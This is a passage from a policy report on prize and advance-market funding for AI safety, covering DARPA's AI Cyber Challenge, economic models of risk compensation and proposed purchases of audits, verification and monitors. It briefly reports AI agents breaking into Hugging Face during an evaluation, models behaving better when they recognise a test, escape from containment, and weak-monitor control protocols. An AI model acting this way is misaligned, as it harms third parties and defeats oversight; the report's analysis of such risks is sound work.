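All seven finalists released their systems as open-source software, four of them on the day DARPA announced the winners. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. It was also hard to combine the best parts of different systems.

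Chin and colleagues were promoting their own solution, and they acknowledge that three teams had released versions that run on a single machine. Trail of Bits (2025) says its version runs on a laptop. But the general problem is real, and fixing it took little work. Moving each of three parts of Team Atlanta's system to a common platform took between one and about four person-days. On one computer, with a limit of $50 in model fees per run, the adapted system found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. DARPA could have required prize winners to produce a version that runs on an ordinary machine.

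DARPA offered another $1.4 million for using the technology in real software. Each finalist could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, several times what a patch cost in the final, although the teams also had to adapt their systems to unfamiliar software and deal with its maintainers. This second offer was closer to an advance market commitment than the contest because it paid for each use.

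Real flaws were also harder to count than planted ones. DARPA reported 18 discoveries from the final, Zhang and colleagues reported 25, and Woeste reported 27. Some of the 27 turned out not to be security problems. For instance, the maintainers of the document library Apache POI warn users to expect errors when it reads a bad file, so an input that triggers one isn't evidence of a security problem. The contest's test was objective, but it didn't always match what the software's owners considered a flaw.

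Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, had taken in Chin and colleagues' platform in April 2026. The foundation also hosts the system from *All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain*. Although the team placed fourth in the contest, its system has since found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and the people who maintain those projects have already fixed 36 of them.

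The contest's most visible commercial effect was that several members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft and helped build MDASH, a system that had found 16 flaws in Windows by May 2026. Microsoft says the system drew on lessons from the contest, but at that point only its engineers and a few customers could use it. A sponsor who pays for open tools may therefore also train people who go on to build private ones.

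It is hard to say how much of this DARPA caused. Zhang and colleagues note that general-purpose models got much better at finding and fixing flaws in early 2026. AI companies also had many other reasons to work on this. Trail of Bits now reports 466 accepted fixes from a programme covering 70 projects, far more than any team managed in the contest, and some of that success must come from better models.

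Now that flaws are easier to find, the time to review them has also become scarce. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) reports that maintainers have received so many AI-generated reports that some no longer accept them. Curl used to pay a bounty for each flaw, a kind of standing prize, but closed the scheme because reviewers could not keep up with unconfirmed claims. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

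AI-written entries could make any AI safety prize expensive to judge. When the Alignment Research Center ran its contest, a person had to spend hours or days writing a plausible proposal. An AI system can now write hundreds, and if experts have to read each one, judging could cost more than the prize. Organizers can use an automatic test to judge that many entries, but only if passing the test means the work is good.

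### Does an objective test lead to usable work?

The table orders the contests from most to least reliant on opinion. It leaves out Martian's prize and the hidden-trigger contest, which are too recent to judge by later use.

| Contest | How judges decided | Prize money | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Experts looked for a case where the idea fails | $274,000 paid | A catalogue of ideas and objections, but no working method |
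| SafeBench | Experts compared finished benchmarks | $250,000 paid | At least two benchmarks that governments used |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Measured trend, then a panel | $55,000 paid of $250,000 | 11 tasks, most of which larger models overturned |
| Anthropic's filter challenge | Whether the model answered forbidden questions | $55,000 paid | Examples of attacks on filters that Anthropic went on to use |
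| AI Cyber Challenge | Software reran the crash and tested the patch | About $30 million | Seven open systems and repairs to real software |

The contest with the most objective test, the AI Cyber Challenge, produced the most usable work, and the contest that relied most on opinion produced the least. But the AI Cyber Challenge also had more than 100 times as much money as any other contest in the table, and it paid its finalists along the way. Its goal was also within reach because fuzzing and coding agents already worked. Nobody knew how to begin solving the diamond problem, which is partly why the judges had no test for it. A larger prize or a stricter test might not have helped solve it.

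SafeBench is an exception to the pattern. Its judging was subjective, but people quickly started using the winning entries because entrants had to submit something that worked. A funder who can't write an objective test could still ask for a finished tool instead of a proposal.

The five contests differed too much in purse and target to show which of these explanations is right. None had a comparison group, so they also can't show how much of the work would have happened anyway, or whether a prize works better than a grant of the same size. The English farm shows suggest a way to find out. A funder planning several AI safety contests could publish a list of suitable topics, choose their order at random, and check whether work on each topic increases when its turn comes.

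## Economic models of AI developers facing cheaper safety

A developer that gets a cheap safety tool can run the same system at lower risk, or build a more capable system at the same risk as before. The five invented developers at the start of this report could only buy a safety measure or skip it. Economists have built models in which developers also choose how fast to develop AI. Nobody has fitted these models to data on how real developers respond to cheaper safety, so they show only what follows from their assumptions.

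### One developer without rivals

Cheaper safety can increase danger even without a race. In the model in *Notes on risk compensation*, a single lab chooses the capability C of the system it deploys after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If the lab avoids one, it gains C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k.

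Suppose k is 10. When S is 20, the lab chooses a capability of 10 and the chance of survival is 61%. If outsiders double S to 40, it becomes worthwhile for the lab to triple capability to 30, even though the chance of survival falls to 47%.

The result changes once capability reaches a ceiling. If the lab can't go beyond 30, doubling S again to 80 raises the chance of survival to 69%. Aviation may have followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes in total. Later improvements made flying much safer, because pilots gain little from flying recklessly. Racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster, seem to offset much more of any safety improvement.

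Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar model of rival developers, in which a safety breakthrough that everyone shares can leave total risk unchanged because each developer uses it to build a more capable system. If developers are already at the limit of performance, the breakthrough always reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, because they are already at that limit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that states, too, may partly or wholly undo safety improvements when they aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

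### Cheaper computing and cheaper safety

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses X_p units for performance and X_s for safety, it achieves

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ),

where p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. An s of 9 means a 90% chance. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A high θ therefore means a high safety tax.

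Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, unless somebody causes a disaster, in which case every developer loses d.

Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). More computing therefore makes a developer safer only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of computing makes them safer if and only if

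θ > α/β.

The paper's introduction states this condition backwards, but its equations and simulations support the version above. Jensen and colleagues checked that version numerically for many parameter values but did not prove it.

Developers use computing for more than safety, so cheaper computing also lowers the cost of their other work. An advance market commitment for safety tools would lower only the cost of safety. The model can cover this case because, when α is one half, cutting the price of safety computing by 75% has the same effect as doubling A.

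The table shows the effects of both kinds of price cut for two identical developers, with α, β and d all equal to one half. A differs between columns so that each developer always starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the combined chance 19%.

| Chance of a disaster | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any price cut | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| All computing 75% cheaper | 15.5% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
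| Only safety computing 75% cheaper | 12.5% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| The same cut, if developers kept their spending unchanged | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Cheaper computing helps in the first column, has no effect in the second and does harm in the third. Cheaper safety helps in all three, but developers offset between a quarter and a half of the gain. When θ is 1.5, they spend 20% less on safety and 44% more on performance than before.

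A funder should therefore prefer products that are useful only for safety. General computing credits could make matters worse, and a developer could quietly divert credits meant for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources can also raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market, though it always brings advanced AI sooner.

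### Subsidising the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues find that helping the developer that worries most about disasters doesn't reliably work, though it seems the obvious choice for a funder. Suppose a disaster would be as bad for one developer as winning would be good (d = 1), and would not harm the other (d = 0). Suppose also that more capable systems are no harder to make safe (θ = 0), and that the chance of a disaster starts at 16.4%.

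Half-price computing lowers the risk of disaster to 15.5% if the careful developer gets it and to 14.2% if the careless one does. When the careful developer gets the discount, its rival is less likely to win. The rival then has less to protect, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 10.0% to 10.6%.

When θ is above α/β, a subsidy that makes computing cheaper for two identical developers raises the risk. A small discount for just one of them has about half that effect, and would still raise the risk if that developer were slightly more careful than its rival.

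The definition of "careful" also matters. A careful developer may be one that believes safety is hard to achieve. In that case, if only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising its rival, provided the rival is overconfident enough. A very large subsidy to any single developer also works, though it creates a near-monopoly, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn that this result may fail if developers value performance for its own sake.

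### When arriving first pays

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses "prize" to mean the commercial reward for leading the market. In the model, this reward is one of the main causes of danger, and nobody offers money for safety.

In the model, three labs each spend a fixed 5% of their computing on safety, choose what share to spend on capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival, by 2.5.

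A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this threshold, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, the threshold is 0.25 points. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

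Gan then models more productive safety research. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs did not speed up. Instead, they raise the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Doubling productivity lowers it to 44%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the labs' shift toward capability research cancels 26% to 34% of the would-be reduction in risk. Making the contest half as sensitive to a lead cuts the risk to 49%, nearly as much as doubling the productivity of safety research does.

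Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, racing labs would use the rest for capability research, and the risk would be 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then sets how strongly the contest rewards a lead so that the model produces that share. The model can therefore show how strongly the contest would have to reward a lead to explain such a race, but not that real labs behave this way.

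A more serious limitation for studying pull funding is that labs in the model can't choose how much computing to use for safety. Gan fixes the amount because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so labs would otherwise move all the computing they use for customers into safety. The model shows what happens after safety improves, but not whether a lab would buy safety improvements at a lower price.

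Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Each firm can watch the other, so each may hold back as long as the other does.

When safety advances faster, firms give up less profit by holding back. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year. If safety advances at a fifth of the firms' top speed, keeping pace with it is more profitable than racing only if racing carries a disaster hazard of at least 8% a year. That threshold falls to 4% if safety advances at three fifths of top speed.

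But a firm that expects its rival to race may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Cheaper safety can therefore make an unwritten agreement easier to keep, but the firms still have to trust each other to keep it.

### Safety that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a different kind of market, in which one company provides an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for training data that makes such mistakes rarer. In this market, there is no race or catastrophe, and extra safety training never makes the model less useful.

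In this setting, competition leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it must bargain for its share of the benefit after doing the work, much like a vaccine maker facing hold-up.

A subsidy can raise safety if it goes to the right company. Each firm adds its own training to the provider's until it reaches a target level. If accidents are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, a subsidy that halves the firms' training costs raises their target by 59% and cuts accidents by 21%. A small subsidy to the provider has no effect on safety while the firms are still adding training, because they cut back by as much as the provider adds. If the provider already does more training than the firms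 would want to pay for, the subsidy should go to the provider instead.

Tsoy's main results are formulas rather than estimates from data. They cover toxic answers and bad advice, which harm a paying customer, but have little bearing on dangers to everyone.

### Rewarding safe conduct

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and developers tend to copy whoever does best. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings.

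With these speeds and a chance of disaster above 33%, everyone is better off if all developers act safely. But unsafe conduct still spreads when the chance is below 78%, so incentives for safety are useful between those two figures. The money cost of safety hardly affects either figure, because the prize for winning the race is so much larger. A funder would therefore achieve little by making safety cheaper unless it also made safe developers faster.

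Han and colleagues study a reward in which safe developers give up some of their own speed to speed each other up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If each gives up 0.5 units of speed to add 1.5 to the other's, developers that reward safety can hold out against unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 56%, instead of 78% without the reward. However, they lose out to safe developers that accept help and give none. An outside funder could avoid this problem by paying for the help.

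Punishment, which slows unsafe developers, reduces unsafe conduct in more cases than rewards do. But when the risk is low, it can hold back fast development that would have left everyone better off. Rewards did not have this side effect, so Han and colleagues think they are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

### Paying private regulators

Governments could also license private companies to check AI developers. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show that paying these regulators only when they catch a violation can backfire.

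Suppose good detection tools cost a regulator 1 for each company it checks and catch 60% of violations, while a regulator without them catches none. If the government pays 2 for each violation caught, the tools bring in an average of 1.2 for each violating company checked, which is more than they cost. But developers can see which regulators have the tools. If a 60% chance of being caught deters them, they behave safely, and the regulator spends 1 per company and earns nothing. It then stops investing in the tools, and the developers go back to being unsafe.

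Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that miss a violation. With a payment of 1.2, a competent regulator whose developers behave safely keeps 0.2 after costs. A regulator without good tools for detecting violations misses them, loses the payment and ends up with nothing. The payment must exceed 1 in this example, or 1.33 if such a regulator would still catch half of all violations.

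However, the government still needs capable inspectors because it has to discover missed violations itself. Generous payments can also lead to over-regulation where the risk is low. A funder that pays AI evaluators for each dangerous flaw they report could face the same problem, because a good evaluator may deter the flaws it is paid to find.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Who chooses | What gets cheaper or earns a reward | Helps | Does nothing | Harms |
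|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Notes on risk compensation* | One lab | Safety work by outsiders | Capability is at its ceiling | k is zero and capability has no ceiling | k is positive and capability is far from its ceiling |
| Modeling Cooperation | Rival developers | Shared safety research | Developers are at peak performance | They spend the whole gain on performance | Rarely |
| Jensen and colleagues | Rival developers | Computing, for identical developers | θ is below α/β | θ equals α/β | θ is above α/β |
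| Gan | Three labs | More productive safety research | In every improvement tested, but only partly | No such case | No such case |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Faster safety progress | Firms trust each other to hold back | Firms expect a race | No such case |
| Tsoy | A provider and its customers | Safety training | The subsidy goes to the right company | It goes to the wrong one | No such case |
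| Han and colleagues | Safe and unsafe developers | Speed for safe developers | Middling risk and cheap, strong rewards | Very low or very high risk | No such case |
| Bova and colleagues | Private regulators and developers | Checks on developers | Regulators lose pay for missed violations | They earn pay only for catches | Payments are generous and risk is low |

The most important assumption is how much a developer gains from extra capability. *Notes on risk compensation* assumes no limit on this gain until capability reaches a ceiling, so the lab keeps increasing capability. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that each further gain is worth less than the last, so a developer that becomes more powerful in any way spends more on safety.

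The value of a lead matters almost as much. Firms in Tsoy's model gain nothing by being early, while labs in Gan's model gain a great deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies can also benefit from arriving late, for instance by learning from the leader's research. They add that an AI race may have no finish line. If so, models with a single large prize probably exaggerate how much cheaper safety tempts developers to go faster.

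Experiments can test parts of these models cheaply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game. A safe move advances a player by 1 and costs money, while an unsafe move advances the player by 1.5 and adds to the risk that a winner suffers a setback. Both experiments varied the size of that risk. Varying the cost of the safe move instead would show whether cheaper safety changes behaviour when safe moves remain just as slow relative to unsafe ones.

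Engineers could estimate θ by applying one safety method to increasingly capable models and measuring how much more computing it takes to keep the failure rate constant. Tsoy's predictions are also fairly easy to test, because thousands of firms build products on AI models. A funder could offer a safety subsidy to a random half of them and compare the two groups' accident rates.

There are too few leading developers for a randomized trial, so evidence about them has to come from their own records. The most useful records would show the share of computing they use for safety, how long they test each model and when they release it, before and after a cheaper safety tool arrives. Developers seldom publish these figures, but a funder could require them as a condition of the subsidy. If testing got shorter or releases came sooner after the price fell, developers would probably be using some of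 the saving to move faster.

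## Proposals to buy alignment, interpretability and evaluation tools

Supporters of pull funding for AI safety have so far proposed it in essays but have not drawn up contracts. They worry less about the price of safety tools than about a shortage of grantmakers. They estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. At Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, three people assessed more than $140 million of technical grants in 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which supporters value at nearly $38 billion. If a tenth of that went to technical AI safety, a team of three would need 27 years to assess it at the same pace.

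### The case for paying on results

Somebody has to read every grant application, even if funders hire more grantmakers. With a prize or an AMC, most of the work is writing the specification, and the funder can then pay out $10 million or $1 billion on the same terms. In one version, donors would top up the price each time an AI developer used a tool that met the specification.

Supporters also want to reach people whom grantmakers don't know. They complain that grants depend on personal networks in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and that applicants can wait more than four months for an answer. Anyone can enter a prize contest, and an unknown team can raise money from investors by selling them a share of the company. The investors then have to judge the team, and they lose their own money if they are wrong.

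The other attraction is that the funder can pay later. Donors who hold shares in AI companies expect the shares to rise in value, so they could afford to pay more in a few years. By then, AI systems might also be able to help judge the results.

Contestants also have to wait for the prize money, which weakens the argument for waiting. Suppose a funder's investments grow by 15% a year. To pay a $100 million prize in five years, it has to set aside about $50 million now. If a contestant's investors expect 25% a year, the prize is worth only about $33 million to them today, even if they are certain to win. A $33 million grant would pay for as much work and save the funder about $17 million, provided the funder picked the right team.

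The fund must also still have enough money when payment is due. The World Bank guaranteed the vaccine fund, but a fund that holds AI shares could lose half its value just as a supplier finishes its tool.

AI judges aren't ready either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Later models may do better, but an AI that judges alignment research could have the fault the research is meant to fix.

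### A comparison with grants

Grants can also reach researchers the funder doesn't already know. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, charities and AI companies. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty projects won support from a £27 million fund, an average of about £450,000 each.

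Applicants risked only the time it took to write a proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the smallest grant at £50,000. If 800 teams had each spent that much competing for a prize, they would have spent £40 million in total, one and a half times what the fund had to give. In practice, most would not have entered, and the contest would have favoured teams with savings or investors.

One of the grants went to Stanford researchers who are testing whether a new training method makes models easier to predict. It would have been hard to offer a prize for this work, because nobody yet knows what would count as success or whether it would help. DARPA offered a similar sum in its AI Cyber Challenge, but there a prize suited the work better than grants would have, because software could check whether a contestant had repaired a flaw.

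The Alignment Project is evidence for the complaint that grantmaking is hard to expand. AISI planned to open a second round in the summer but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

### What a funder might buy

Supporters suggest a wide range of targets. The table shows what a contract for each of four targets might contain. Only the last row closely follows a published proposal, and the others are illustrations.

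| Target | Possible specification | Judge | Buyers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | Finds behaviour that researchers have planted in models the supplier has never seen, within a computing budget | An evaluator that keeps the test models secret | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Third-party audit | Examines a model during training and internal use, with guaranteed access and a public report | A body that repeats a sample of the audits | Developers, if laws, insurers or customers insist |
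| Formally verified software | Proves that named code has a named security property | A proof-checking program, once experts have approved the property | Software companies and governments |
| Solution to alignment | Convinces a varied panel of safety researchers, with a high degree of certainty | The panel | Developers, if the method costs them little |

### Interpretability tools

One supporter's illustrative price list includes $1.2 billion for automated circuit tracing, in which software identifies which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour. The list leaves the exact definition blank, and a bad definition could waste the whole sum. For example, a contract might require a tool to explain 99.9% of a model's answers. If the model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, the tool could miss every dangerous case and still pass.

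Hidden test models are a better check, but suppliers may learn to recognise the traces left by planting a behaviour in a model. The funder would need to have several independent teams plant behaviours in different ways, and to keep making new test models as suppliers learned from the old ones.

A developer could also use the tool to make its models more capable. Rethink Priorities raised this concern about alignment prizes in general. It matters more if developers move faster when safety gets cheaper, as several economic models predict.

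Small bounties look more sensible than a billion-dollar purchase, because a funder that defines one badly loses only a small sum and can define the next one better. Supporters suggest paying $50,000 to $500,000 for a single deliverable, such as a verified explanation of one mechanism inside a model or a successful replication of a published experiment.

### Third-party audits

An audit contract has to specify what access evaluators get as well as which tests they run. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using it internally for months. The developer's own monitoring may have gaps that no test of the model can reveal, and a model that recognises a test may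 behave better than usual.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo argues that testing the final model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. If a funder paid for each test of a finished model, an auditor could fulfill the contract and still miss a problem like this. The incident supports Apollo's argument, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to work inside AI companies.

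The vaccine plan's market test can also backfire when applied to audits. A country gains from a vaccine that works, so its willingness to pay $1 is a sign of quality. But a developer that pays part of an auditor's bill may prefer the auditor least likely to find problems. Subsidizing whichever audits developers choose to buy could therefore direct large sums to lenient auditors.

To avoid this, donors could pay for the audits in full, choose each developer's auditor, and have a second team repeat some of the audits. They could withhold part of the first auditor's fee until the second team had finished, much as Bova and colleagues would take money back from private regulators that miss a violation.

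Large orders may not make audits cheaper. Most of the cost is probably skilled labour, and each new model needs fresh work. A funder might save more by paying for reusable parts, such as software that searches records of what AI agents have done.

### Formally verified software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Judging is easy because a small program can check a proof that no human could read. Experts still have to make sure the property is worth proving.

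In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem presented an AI system that had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such work used to take experts years, including 20 person-years for one well-known operating system core. The new proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

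The proofs are useful but narrow. Some show that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the library does what its users want. If a funder paid a fixed sum per library, suppliers would choose small libraries and properties that are easy to prove. The funder would do better to name the libraries that AI companies rely on to contain their models, and to pay more for those that are harder to verify.

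Software of this kind would make it harder for an attacker to steal an AI system, or for the system to break out of the computer it runs on, but even perfect software wouldn't make the system honest. Supporters also hope that someone will build a new kind of model whose good behaviour can be proved, but nobody can yet write "doesn't deceive its users" as a mathematical property.

### A grand prize for alignment

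The most ambitious suggestion is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. A panel of experts would have to judge whether a method will work on AI systems that don't exist yet. A method could satisfy all of them because it works on today's models, then fail on more capable ones.

Investors would have to guess what the panel will decide. If they think a real solution has only a 10% chance of convincing the panel, a $1 billion prize is worth $100 million to a team that has already solved the problem, and much less to one that is just starting. A lower standard of proof would encourage more teams, but it would also make a mistaken award more likely.

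Rethink Priorities guessed in 2022 that a reasonably successful prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research. If a $100 million prize did this, the research would cost about $570 an hour, or more than $1.1 million for a year of full-time work. Hiring researchers would probably be cheaper, although the funder of a prize would owe nothing if nobody solved the problem. The estimate of hours is very rough, since the whole investigation took only about 16 hours.

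The prize might also do little to persuade developers to use the winning method. If the method doubled the computing a developer needed, that safety tax would remain after the winner was paid. Even the prize's proponents think it is better to reward smaller improvements along the way.

Control research, which looks for ways to keep a misaligned AI system from doing harm, offers a more testable target. A supplier would build a monitor from a weak model and try to catch harmful actions by a stronger one that researchers had trained to misbehave. The contract would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum computing budget. The budget is the best part of this idea because it limits how much the monitor adds to the cost of running the AI system.

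It would also need a limit on false alarms. Suppose the strong model takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false, and a developer would soon switch it off. As with Jane Street's planted trigger, success against deliberate misbehaviour may not carry over to accidental misbehaviour.

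The objection that alignment is hard to specify holds for the problem as a whole, but a funder can specify some parts of it, such as a monitor. The funder then needs separate evidence that the monitor works outside the test.

### Paying for what AI will do anyway

AI models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The clearly specified targets that best suit a prize may therefore be the ones that AI will soon reach without one.

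Supporters reply that AI does best when its score can improve gradually, and worst when the goal is clear but nobody knows how to reach it. Prizes would be most useful in the second case. Anthropic's proofs count against this reply, since a proof has a clear goal and it is often unclear how to reach it. But a proof checker gives feedback on each step, so the reply may still hold for targets without such feedback.

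Anthropic did the work without a purchase commitment. If a donor had promised at the start of 2026 to pay $1 million for each verified library, the donor could have owed $123 million for proofs that Anthropic would have produced anyway, though perhaps a few months later.

The waste depends on how likely success was without the prize. If a prize of F raises the chance of success from p to q, the expected cost of each extra success is

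qF/(q − p).

Suppose the prize, F, is $100 million. If it raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, each extra success costs an average of $900 million. If it raises the chance from 10% to 40%, each costs about $133 million. A funder should therefore look for targets that are possible but unlikely to be met without the prize. Those are hard to pick when AI keeps changing the odds.

A contract could reduce the reward each month, so that a tool earns little if AI makes it easy to build. Supporters also suggest restricting some prizes to researchers outside the leading AI companies, who need the money more. If AI agents can do the work, a funder could instead pay for the computing and run them itself.

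Pull funding is left with the work that AI can't do on a computer. An audit, for example, needs people the public trusts and permission to enter the building.

### A specification that has to last

Pfizer and GSK signed the first supply contracts for pneumococcal vaccine in 2010, five years after the Center for Global Development published its plan. AI capabilities are advancing much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models have reached up to 27 hours.

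If the trend continues for five years, task length will double almost 17 times, growing about 100,000-fold. AI in late 2031 could then do in one go what would take a person more than 1,000 working years. The trend may well slow before then, but anyone who specifies tools today for delivery in 2031 is guessing what those tools will have to control.

An AI funder wouldn't need the five years that the vaccine programme took. The programme spent two of those years raising pledges, and a single philanthropist can decide faster than five governments. Frontier signed its first offtake agreement the year after its launch, and governments ordered Covid-19 vaccines within months. But the AI Cyber Challenge took about two years from opening to final, and at the current pace the length of tasks AI can complete would grow a hundredfold in that time.

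Methods also go out of date. Interpretability researchers put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, but interest in them has declined. A funder that had committed to buying better sparse autoencoders would now be paying for a tool that fewer researchers want. Funders can reduce this risk by specifying the result they want and leaving the method open.

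The funder can also make shorter promises, but that defeats much of the purpose of an AMC, because a supplier won't build a company around six months of guaranteed sales. If the funder promises ten years of sales but keeps the right to rewrite the specification, the supplier may fear that the funder will make the requirements harder once the tool exists, which brings back the hold-up problem. A compromise would be to fix the total budget for several years and let an independent committee update the tests on a published schedule. Suppliers would still carry some risk and would want a higher price for it.

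### Developers that build their own tools

The market for tools that control the most advanced AI is very small. The White House accord has only six signatories, and not all of them need the same products. They employ many of the best researchers, have far more computing than outsiders, and can test tools on models nobody else has seen. A large developer may prefer to build its own monitor rather than let a supplier study its systems.

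If it does, an outside supplier has hardly any customers left for its monitor. But hold-up is worst when there are few buyers, because a firm that designs a tool around one developer's systems can't easily sell it elsewhere. A purchase commitment would protect the supplier from hold-up.

Promising suppliers money wouldn't make a developer grant access. Donors should therefore get developers to sign written terms on access and testing before they make that promise. If no developer will sign, the donors will have learned that price isn't the obstacle before committing any money to suppliers.

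Independent evaluation is the most promising of the four targets because it is the only product that a developer can't make for itself, but it still needs a long-term customer.

### Who would keep buying evaluations?

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges create demand for audits, but they are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that reports two years later.

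OpenAI has also taken on four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the evaluation group Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will send six people for four months, or two person-years of work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The first exercise in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks, and no evaluation company could borrow money against contracts this short.

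OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

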